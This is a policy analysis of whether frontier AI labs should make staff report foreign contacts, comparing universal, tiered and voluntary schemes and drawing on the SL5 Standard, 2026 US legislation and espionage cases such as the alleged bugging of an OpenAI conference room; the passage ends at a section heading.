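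Records of people's foreign contacts can be stolen, as happened to the US government. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks for most federal agencies, disclosed that hackers had stolen its investigation records on 21.5 million people. US officials attributed the theft to China, which denied responsibility. The records included questionnaires on which applicants for clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, finances and past drug use. About 1.8 million of the people affected were not applicants themselves, and most of these were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

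The breach shows that contact records attract state hackers and that a government agency can fail to protect them. How much damage followed is less clear. The Washington Post reported that the CIA pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy as a precaution, because China could identify them by checking which embassy staff were missing from the stolen records. There is little public evidence that anyone used the files to blackmail or recruit a particular person, though a successful recruitment would probably stay secret.

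A lab's file would be far smaller, but nearly everyone in it would work at a company that foreign services already want to penetrate, or be close to someone who works there. Recent assessments against RAND's scale suggest that the labs' security is also weak relative to this threat. A foreign service can already learn much from LinkedIn, co-authored papers and social media, so the extra harm would come mainly from what employees had kept private.

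Federal investigators could also subpoena the reports. A US lab would generally have to comply with a valid subpoena, even for reports that employees filed on the understanding that they were routine. An innocent contact can look suspicious to someone who doesn't understand it. In 2015, the Justice Department charged the Temple University physicist Xiaoxing Xi with illegally sharing technology with China, based on emails to Chinese colleagues that investigators had misread. It dropped the charges within months, and AIP notes that Xi later sued, alleging that the department had violated his civil rights.

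A lab can reduce these risks by recording only suspicious contacts and foreign payments, keeping the file off its main network, and deleting harmless reports after a few months. But supporters of a reporting duty hope to find patterns across many reports, and deleting some of them would make that harder. If a recruiter approached five researchers over two years, a security team that deleted harmless-looking invitations every six months might never connect the approaches.

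## The case for a duty limited to staff with the most sensitive access

People who favour a tiered duty accept that reports can warn a lab of attempts to recruit its staff, but they also accept that a rule for everyone would mostly affect honest people with families abroad. They would therefore base the duty on what an employee can access. A researcher who could copy an unreleased model would have to report her foreign contacts wherever she came from, while an accountant at the same company would not.

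### Why the duty would follow access

Insiders with more access can do more harm, and the US government already sets its requirements on this basis. Under SEAD 3, people with Top Secret access must report more than those with Secret access, and ODNI links the sensitivity of a post to both the clearance and the depth of the investigation. Gekker and colleagues suggest that labs could design similar internal systems outside the federal classified programmes, with several levels of access to the weights and other sensitive material.

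Limiting the duty to a smaller group would also ease some of the problems with a universal rule. The security team would receive fewer reports and could read them properly. It would hold records on fewer friends and relatives, although anyone who stole the records could find targets more easily, because nearly every employee in them would be worth recruiting. Employees who disliked the rule could choose a job without it, so accepting it would be closer to the consent that clearance holders give.

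A limited duty would also let the lab penalize an employee without dismissing her, by taking away her access and moving her to other work. An employee on an H-1B visa would keep her job, so the 60-day period for finding a new sponsor wouldn't begin. This helps less if the lab has little for her to do without access. An engineer who maintains servers could probably move to another team, but a specialist in training large models might have to leave anyway.

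An alternative is to draw the line at nationality, as the US government briefly did in June 2026. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published that July, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation.

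A permanent rule of that kind would shut out many of the people who build the models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts Chinese nationals at a double-digit percentage of AI company researchers and adds that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. A tiered duty lets these people keep working as long as they report foreign and suspicious contacts.

### The five levels of the SL5 Standard

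The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains a worked-out version of this idea. The SL5 Task Force wrote it to help US labs become able to reach RAND's highest security level within three to six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50, including decision-makers at AI labs, national security leaders and chip suppliers. The task force published the standard in March 2026 and updated it in June, but still labels it version 0.1 and expects to refine it significantly. The standard lists security officers from the labs as contributors but says this doesn't amount to endorsement.

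Under the standard, a lab gives every position a Sensitivity Level from 1 to 5, based on access to the models it is protecting and to security-critical infrastructure. Level 1 is ordinary corporate access. Level 5 is for the custodians of the weights, who work in separate compartments. The agreement that employees sign grows stricter as they move up:

- at levels 1 and 2, a standard non-disclosure agreement and an acknowledgement that the lab monitors its systems;
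- at level 3, foreign contact reporting and restrictions on second jobs;
- at level 4, notification of travel and an acknowledgement that certain actions need two people's approval;
- at level 5, special protocols for custodians and restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

The contact-reporting duty therefore begins at level 3, and staff at level 2 don't have to report their contacts. But when employees move to a higher level, the lab has to screen them again and have them sign a new agreement, and it can then ask about earlier contacts.

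The standard requires more of junior staff than the list suggests. Everyone, including people at level 1, fills in a "Private SF-86", a background form modelled on the one the government uses for clearances. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1, shortening to every 13 months at level 5, and adds interviews with the employee and her referees at levels 4 and 5. If the private form keeps the government's questions about foreign relatives and contacts, the lab will still collect much of this information from all its staff. It would then hold the large file that opponents of reporting worry about, even though only some employees had a continuing duty to report. A lab could avoid this by reserving the long form for level 3 and above.

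The task force admits that private vetting is "inherently limited". A lab may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers, to meet the threat the task force has in mind. Contact reports have the same weakness, because a lab has few ways to check the names in them. The task force also hasn't settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. That is a problem for a scheme meant to ignore nationality, because a US lab can check a work history in the United States more easily than one in China.

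The scheme is clearest about its highest level, level 5. Only people at that level may go unescorted into the hardened areas that house the protected network, and two authorised people must be there at all times. At least one custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. A lab with controls like these would know exactly who was at level 5.

*The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, a separate document that the task force dates to November 2025, sets the boundaries of the middle levels. Luis Cosio of the task force, posting on the forum Hacker News as luiscosio, compared it to "a practical clearance system for AI assets". The lab labels each asset by its sensitivity and uses the label to decide who may have access. This is harder to do for an idea that came up in a meeting than for a file on a server.

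### Graduated vetting for foreign staff

The proposal in Just Security also matches scrutiny to access, but it starts from export law, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. For most foreign employees, a lab would check only their legal status and whether they appear on government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber abilities, would get a deeper review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny. For them, a lab could draw on official guidelines for deciding security clearances, and combine a detailed questionnaire with continuous vetting.

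The duty would cover people who only use an unreleased model, because internal models tend to be more capable than the public versions and have fewer restrictions. An employee could get such a model to produce controlled technical information that no one at the company had written down. An ordinary company can log who opened which file, but a file log would not record this kind of access. The article recommends that AI labs log what staff ask their models and what the models produce.

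This is a plan for vetting, so for most people it means answering the lab's questions, whereas a contact-reporting duty requires employees to come forward when something happens. The plan also covers only foreign persons, because the law it is meant to satisfy does, and this leaves a large gap in the defence against espionage. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist convicted of lying about his Chinese ties, was an American citizen, so a lab that followed only this plan would not have reviewed his contacts. The SL5 scheme is better here because it assigns a level to every position, whoever holds it.

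### Secrets that people carry in their heads

A tiered duty is easiest to defend if the main thing to protect is the model weights, because a lab can list the people able to copy them. But that group may be large at first. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that gathering data and training a large model takes many teams, and that many people end up with access to the weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it. A lab would have to restrict access in this way before a duty based on access to the weights could be narrow.

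Algorithmic secrets are a more serious difficulty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A small team can keep some secrets, but many techniques are useful only if engineers and IT staff across the company know them well enough to apply them. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might also reveal a method to someone without permission to see it, and the list of authorised people would then omit someone who knows the method.

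Staff also take what they know to other companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI now employs over 400 former Apple employees. In a lawsuit, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires. If that is true, a job interview can work much like an approach from a foreign service. The SL5 Standard adds restrictions on former employees only at level 5. Many people who know a lab's training methods would never need custody of its weights.

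Researchers disagree about how much protecting algorithmic secrets matters. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, names weights and algorithmic secrets as the two key assets. It says labs have years to prepare to protect the weights but need to protect the secrets "starting yesterday". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also judges that security for algorithmic secrets is probably the more neglected of the two. But Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce", since models with publicly available weights are not far behind closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. If so, a lab could limit the duty to staff with access to the weights and lose little protection.

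The gap could be small even if secrets are valuable, because secrets may leak or rivals may quickly rediscover them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But companies and universities published many of those advances, so the figure doesn't measure the value of an unpublished one.

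The public record of theft favours a duty that covers more staff. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But Gekker and colleagues cite the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of trade secrets, including chip designs and training software, to benefit China. A duty limited to people who handle weights might not have applied to him. However, a state that had stolen weights would have strong reason to hide it, and a single theft could do enough damage to justify strict rules for people who handle weights even without a documented case.

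### Counting who would have to report

A hypothetical lab has 4,000 employees, half of them researchers and engineers, and everyone under the duty files four reports of foreign contacts a year. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how the choice of who must report changes the scheme.

| Where the lab draws the line | Who must report | People | Share of staff | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
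| Weights | Staff who can copy or move the weights | 80 | 2% | 320 |
| Unreleased models | Those 80, and 620 who use or test models before release | 700 | 17.5% | 2,800 |
| Research secrets | Those 700, and 1,100 who know important unpublished methods | 1,800 | 45% | 7,200 |
| No line | Everyone | 4,000 | 100% | 16,000 |

If each report takes a security officer 20 minutes to check, limiting the duty to people with access to model weights would create about 107 hours of work a year, which one person could fit around other tasks. Extending it to everyone who knows research secrets would create 2,400 hours, more than a full-time job. Those 1,800 people might include 1,650 of the 2,000 researchers and engineers, along with 150 executives, product managers and assistants who attend their meetings. The duty would then be close to universal for technical staff and would mainly exempt people in sales,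 law and finance.

The middle line would cover 4,000 people instead of 700 if the lab let all its staff try new models before release, as software companies often do with their products. The lab could avoid this by counting only the people who use models with the safeguards removed, or who can see how a model was trained, but then it would again have to decide which knowledge is sensitive.

Restricting who knows about each project could reduce the number of people who have to report. OpenAI has used "tenting", under which only people admitted to a project may know about it. SiliconANGLE reported that for the o1 model this kept each team's code, data and even conversations separate. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which one team filters spam out of training data and another looks for hidden messages, so that no single insider understands the whole process. Suppose the hypothetical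 lab limited its three most valuable secrets to 300 people, none of whom could copy the weights. Including the 80 who could, the duty would cover 380 people, or 9.5% of the staff.

That would be a reasonable number, but reaching it would slow the lab's research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for algorithmic secrets than for weights, because protecting the secrets means restricting what people discuss and write down every day. A lab that wouldn't otherwise accept those restrictions is unlikely to accept them just to shorten a reporting list. For a lab that already has compartments, a tiered duty adds fairly little burden.

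The lab would also have to recognise its most valuable secrets early. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, when few people could have known how much would depend on it. If a lab waited until a method had proved its worth, hundreds of people would already know it.

The lab would also need to remove people from the list regularly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some methods give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks, while others stay valuable for years. When a method became public or obsolete, the lab could end the duty for people who had to report only because they knew it. Otherwise the list would grow with every project, since people who change teams still remember what they learned on their previous team.

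## The case for voluntary reporting and government advice

A security team usually hears about an odd dinner or message only from the employee involved. People who favour voluntary reporting would therefore invite reports from all employees, whatever their access, and penalise nobody for not reporting.

The main argument for voluntary reporting is that people report more, and sooner, when they don't expect to be investigated themselves. Suppose a researcher has three pleasant video calls with a foreign consultant, and on the fourth he asks what data her team trains on. If reporting is compulsory, she may already be in breach for not reporting the earlier calls, and she would have to admit this to report the question. She has broken no rule if reporting is voluntary, so she can mention the question the same afternoon.

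A duty to report also can't force an employee to share the most useful details. A form can require the consultant's name, his nationality and the dates of the calls. But the security team would learn more from what he asked and what she told him, and she will probably keep that part short if she is worried about her job.

A voluntary channel also avoids most of the legal risk. The lab doesn't have to question anyone about relatives or nationality, and it doesn't fire anyone for failing to report a contact, so employees have fewer grounds to sue. But if the lab takes a Chinese-born engineer off a project because she reported a call from an old classmate, she may have a discrimination claim even though reporting was optional. A lab can also start a voluntary scheme without waiting for its rivals, since few researchers would change jobs over a request they can decline.

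### Would people use it?

Neither AI labs nor the governments that advise them appear to have published figures on how many employees use such channels. The best evidence that a voluntary scheme can attract many reports comes from aviation. Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which removes names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

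Filing a report protects pilots from a penalty they might otherwise face, a motive that lab employees would lack. An employee who lets a secret slip has usually broken her non-disclosure agreement, so a lab could create a similar motive by promising not to punish anyone who promptly reports having said too much to a stranger. But pilots mostly report errors, and an employee may find it harder to report a friend. The aviation scheme also works alongside mandatory reporting, since aircraft operators must still notify the government of accidents and serious incidents.

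Even a voluntary reporting channel that most people ignore could expose a broad recruitment campaign. If a front company invites five researchers to consult for it, and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting the invitation, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The chance that at least two report, which might let the security team see a pattern, is about 47%. If each researcher has a 60% chance of reporting, those figures rise to 99% and 91%.

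When a patient recruiter approaches only one researcher, however, the lab's chance of hearing about it is just that researcher's chance of reporting it, 30% or 60%. The figures for five researchers are also somewhat optimistic, since colleagues often stay silent for the same reasons. Much therefore depends on whether requiring reports or inviting them produces the higher reporting rate.

### What the channel needs

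Staff should know in advance whom to call, and the contact should be a named person, preferably one with no say over their pay or projects. They also need an answer within a day or so, because an employee who gets a message from a stranger has to decide whether to reply. ODNI's *Secure Innovation*, guidance for technology companies from its National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), advises companies to tell the people involved the outcome of a concern, since this strengthens confidence in reporting.

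The lab would also have to promise that reports won't go automatically to human resources or the FBI. It could publish the few cases in which it would pass a report on, such as a threat of violence, evidence of a crime or a legal requirement, and promise to tell the employee first where the law allows. Without such a promise, an employee who wants advice about a relative's strange request can't know whether reporting it will start an investigation.

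### What silence would mean

Critics reply that if a year passes without a report under a voluntary scheme, the security team can't tell whether nobody approached the lab's staff or nobody bothered to mention it. They add that an employee who hides a year of dinners with a foreign diplomat has broken no reporting rule, so the lab lacks the clear grounds for acting that a duty to report would provide.

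The employees who report voluntarily may also be those with the least to fear. A lab could receive hundreds of reports about clumsy messages on LinkedIn and none from an employee being coerced by a foreign state. Managers who judged safety by the number of reports would then think the lab was safer than it is.

The critics' point is strongest for hidden payments, but a lab can deal with those separately. Many employers require staff to disclose outside jobs, and a lab with such a rule could act against an employee who hid a second salary while keeping the reporting of friendships voluntary. It would still have no rule against concealing an unpaid relationship. If it dismissed an employee for concealing one anyway, her colleagues might conclude that she had lost her job for having a foreign friend, and report less themselves.

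### What US agencies ask of technology firms

US counterintelligence agencies have mostly relied on voluntary reporting by companies outside the classified system. In a recent video, Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that virtual recruitment has largely replaced "spy movie" tactics, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*. Citizen Portal reported that he recommended that anyone with concerns contact the local FBI field office, and that he said the bureau was willing to meet companies, accept leads and provide assistance. An employee can contact the FBI without telling her employer.

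Rozhavsky also gave the rule of thumb that someone who asks you to write a white paper or to consult is "usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents". That can't be true in general for AI researchers, who get such requests from investors, customers and journals. Staff who believed it would overwhelm a security team with reports of legitimate offers. The rule might still be a sensible warning about unsolicited offers from strangers who won't name their client.

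The NCSC's advice comes from a joint campaign by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which issued shared guidance for technology start-ups in October 2024. The guidance came a year after the countries' spy chiefs met the industry in Silicon Valley, according to RNZ's *Five Eyes alliance gives security guidance for tech start-ups* (2024). The ODNI version states that it should be "easy and routine for employees to report concerns". It advises companies to handle those concerns "sensitively and without apportioning blame" and to train all staff in how to raise them.

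This advice covers security worries in general. It has no list of foreign contacts that employees should report and no penalty for silence, and companies are free to ignore it. It is also mild toward disgruntled employees, recommending a response that helps them overcome their difficulties. The British edition, *Secure Innovation* (2023), from the UK's protective security agency (NPSA), opens by stressing how much British research depends on international partnerships and an international workforce. A rule that made staff wary of foreign colleagues would fit badly with that.

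The NSA, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, has described its role as collaboration. In a December 2026 statement, it said of the AI labs that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In the same statement, the NSA offered to help the labs defend themselves and did not mention any duty for companies or their employees to report contacts.

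Voluntary reporting to the government requires an official who will respond. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 that a founder who faces a suspicious foreign approach "should know whom to call" and should get useful help. His testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, proposed a graduated partnership in which the government offers strategically important companies a designated counterintelligence contact, threat intelligence and voluntary security assessments. Companies would take on stronger obligations only when they received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

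Feith's testimony supports the voluntary approach most clearly for start-ups. He wants frontier AI labs to meet "serious standards" for privileged access and monitoring, in return for classified intelligence and help with investigations and vetting. He also says their security must address undisclosed affiliations. A lab with voluntary contact reporting could satisfy him, but it would probably need other security measures too.

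The agencies may now have less capacity for such help. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported that ODNI was considering cuts to the NCSC. The Bulwark, citing data obtained by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, reported that FBI director Kash Patel had reassigned nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents to immigration enforcement. The reassignments could also make foreign-born employees more nervous about calling a field office.

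The White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI by July 2026, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), although it had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific tasks to protect quantum research. A lab that told its staff to rely on government advice might therefore get that advice slowly, so its own named contact would need to be able to help without it.

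### Letters, guidance and bills in 2026

The US government paid much more attention to insiders at AI companies in 2026, but its new measures concern what companies tell the government, not what employees tell their companies. Congress could impose either requirement without the other. For example, it could require a lab to tell the Pentagon about a theft without requiring researchers to report foreign or suspicious contacts to the lab.

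**The Grassley and Banks letters.** On 29 April, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The standard letter, published in Office of Senator Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), asked nine questions and requested answers by 26 May. (Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave the deadline as 20 May.)

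The senators asked how each company vets staff, how many people can access its model weights, how many of those are Chinese nationals, and which roles it closes to them. They also asked what the company would tell the government if it suspected that a foreign-linked actor had copied weights or other sensitive information. They did not ask whether employees must report their contacts. The letters are requests, so the companies have no legal duty to answer, and none appears to have published a reply. The answers would help show how many people the narrowest tiered duty would cover, since that is roughly the number with access to the weights.

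President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence and "assisting with personnel vetting" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Agencies therefore don't have to offer help with vetting, and companies can decline it. The provision doesn't require companies or employees to report anything.

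The 120 days ran out by the end of October. The NSA's December statement suggests some collaboration is under way, but it is unclear whether any vetting help has begun. The threat intelligence might matter more than vetting help for a voluntary reporting channel, because a lab could use it to check the organisations that staff mention.

In June, Republican congressman Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a House amendment directing the Pentagon to give its AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats within 180 days of the law's enactment (Jackson 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The guidance would cover vetting, access controls and monitoring, and recommend a framework based on how sensitive each person's access is. The amendment would not require contractors to adopt any of it. Its only reporting requirement is that the Secretary of Defense report to Congress by July 2028.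 It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

Congress has been willing to impose binding rules on other parts of AI security. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a security framework that Pentagon contractors must follow for the AI they supply, including model weights and source code, according to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon about national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and about material vulnerabilities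 or worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

All of these duties fall on the company. As Vincent describes the bill, it would not require employees to report foreign contacts to their employer. It also might not cover Anthropic, an important lab, because the Pentagon left the company out of the agreements it announced in May, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models.

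The bill has not become law. Banks said on Fox that legislation requiring AI contractors to report potential insider threats was part of the annual defence bill. The defence bill was still pending on 2 November, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups wanted to use it to extend the legal protection companies get for sharing information about cyber threats. A report about an employee's friend would probably fall outside that protection unless it also concerned a cyber threat.

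### Could a lab still promise confidentiality?

A voluntary channel is attractive because a company can promise employees that their reports will stay internal, but a duty to report to the government could undermine that promise. The reportable incidents in an earlier Gillibrand bill include foreign adversaries' attempts to obtain sensitive AI information through "insider threats, compromised personnel, covert affiliations, or other deceptive means" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). If a researcher told her lab that a cousin had asked for code on behalf of a Chinese ministry, the lab might have to tell the Pentagon, though it could try to leave out her name.

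A law requiring labs to report foreign approaches could strengthen or weaken their own rules for employees. A company that must report these approaches has a reason to make employees disclose them, because it can report only the ones it knows about. But if the reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident, a company that asks its staff fewer questions will have fewer incidents to report. The law might therefore need to protect companies that encourage staff to come forward, or it could leave the government knowing less.

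## How far foreign states target AI lab staff

How much reporting a lab should require depends partly on how often foreign states target its employees. People who want everyone to report believe that recruiters already approach staff in many different roles, while those who favour a tiered duty expect recruiters to concentrate on the few employees with valuable access. Supporters of voluntary reporting need only assume that approaches are common enough for staff to want advice. Opponents of any duty don't usually deny that states spy on AI companies, but they doubt that recruitment is common enough to justify penalising someone for not reporting a friend.

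No court appears to have found, in a public case, that a foreign intelligence service recruited an employee of a frontier AI lab. The strongest evidence comes from criminal cases, where the defence can challenge the facts. Companies know what has happened to them, but they choose what to disclose. Officials may have seen classified evidence, but they usually give warnings without examples. Anonymous accounts are the hardest to check.

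### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, and OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

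Security footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room on several dates, though he was not authorised to use it. Prosecutors allege that he went in on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), they also allege that security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found his wallet and a second, similar recorder. Investigators say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

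The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with one count of "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that his trial starts on 20 January 2027. The charge doesn't require prosecutors to show that he meant to give the recordings to anyone.

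In late October, EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported that investigators were considering an economic espionage charge against him. By early December, prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI says it hasn't found proof that he stole any customer data or source code.

Prosecutors say that Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's headquarters, discussed Saudi AI projects over WhatsApp with a member of the royal family and was also in touch with the kingdom's communications ministry. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the royal told him Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and that he replied "100". AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security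 lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that the royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and cites a court filing alleging that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Prosecutors said he had planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son on 12 October on one-way tickets. Prosecutors allege in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* that his family left without him after the arrest, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount.

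On 24 November Tse changed his mind and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that this argument wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

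Prosecutors asked the court the next day to send Alfozan back to jail. They say investigators have found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. His lawyer says he has complied with the terms of his release and is not a flight risk. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December, but it is unclear what the judge decided.

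If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, they are strong evidence that Alfozan eavesdropped on his employer, but they don't establish that he did it for Saudi Arabia. Someone might record executives to get ahead at work, to trade on what they say or to take the information to a new job. It is also fairly ordinary for a Saudi engineer to talk to Saudi officials about working in Saudi Arabia, since many countries try to bring their experts home.

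Supporters of a reporting duty can still point to this case. A rule covering foreign job offers would have required Alfozan to tell OpenAI about the royal's approach, and the company could then have considered whether he should keep his access. But OpenAI discovered the alleged spying by finding the recorder, and the researchers consulted for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

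### Cases at other technology companies

The best-proven example of a foreign state recruiting staff at a Silicon Valley company also involves Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. According to Scripps News, prosecutors alleged that he began working for the kingdom in 2014, a week after he met a foreign official in London, and received $100,000 and an expensive watch. A jury found him guilty on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. In *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, the Department of Justice accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of passing on private information about users.

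Saudi Arabia wanted data on its critics, so the Twitter case is weak evidence about demand for AI secrets. As in the Sinovel case, an exemption for official duties could have excused the important contact from reporting, because Abouammo's job included meeting people from the region. A rule requiring employees to report payments would have covered the money and the watch.

More recently, prosecutors charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military and intelligence agencies. Constantin lists the case among those that have made state espionage a concern in Silicon Valley. But prosecutors can prove stalking without showing that a government was behind it, so the case is weak evidence of Russian recruitment. It is better evidence that technology staff need someone to call, since an employee who notices a stranger following her will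 probably want help whether or not her employer requires a report.

### What companies disclose

Anthropic's November filing reports that applicants have used false identities, but it describes pressure on employees only as a risk. US securities law penalises companies for misleading investors, which makes the statement about applicants more credible than a press release. The same law encourages companies to list every plausible risk, so the warning about pressure may reflect lawyers' caution as much as any incident.

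North Korea has placed many remote workers at US companies under borrowed identities, largely to earn money for its government rather than to obtain secrets.

OpenAI has been less specific. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told AsiaOne that it is among the world's most targeted organisations and that it invests heavily in protection from insiders, criminals and nation-states. She was answering criticism of the company's security, so the company had an obvious interest in describing the threat as severe. A lab could provide better evidence by publishing how many approaches its staff report each year and how many it judges serious, without identifying anyone.

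### Officials' warnings

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that China would use many methods to steal American AI. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, argued that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had diverted resources from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that private companies now made up more of what counterintelligence must protect.

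These witnesses understand how intelligence services choose targets, and their reasoning is sensible. But Defense One's account of the hearing includes no example of a foreign service approaching a lab employee. The NSA's December statement that foreign services are targeting the labs' people is more direct evidence, because the NSA collects intelligence on those services. That statement also included no cases or numbers, so we can't tell from it whether a lab should expect two approaches a year or two hundred.

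Officials sometimes claim more than their evidence shows. When the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting intellectual property "from foreign threats". Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, called the arrest a matter of national security and linked it to people who "seek to steal our technology". The charge was for intercepting conversations, and six weeks later the judge saw no sign of espionage in the evidence. Prosecutors may still prove espionage, but a lab that wrote its policy on the day of the announcement would have relied on an untested claim.

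### Anonymous accounts

Five people told AsiaOne that some OpenAI employees had worried about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They said foreign governments could get sensitive information fairly easily, partly because the company kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one doesn't contain the model weights.

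The sources also described recent improvements. One said that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, criticised the industry under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

All this is evidence that spies could have learned a lot at OpenAI, but not that they tried. It matters more for a tiered reporting duty, because a single shared repository would have put much of the engineering staff on the reporting list.

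### Jensen Huang and the question of executives

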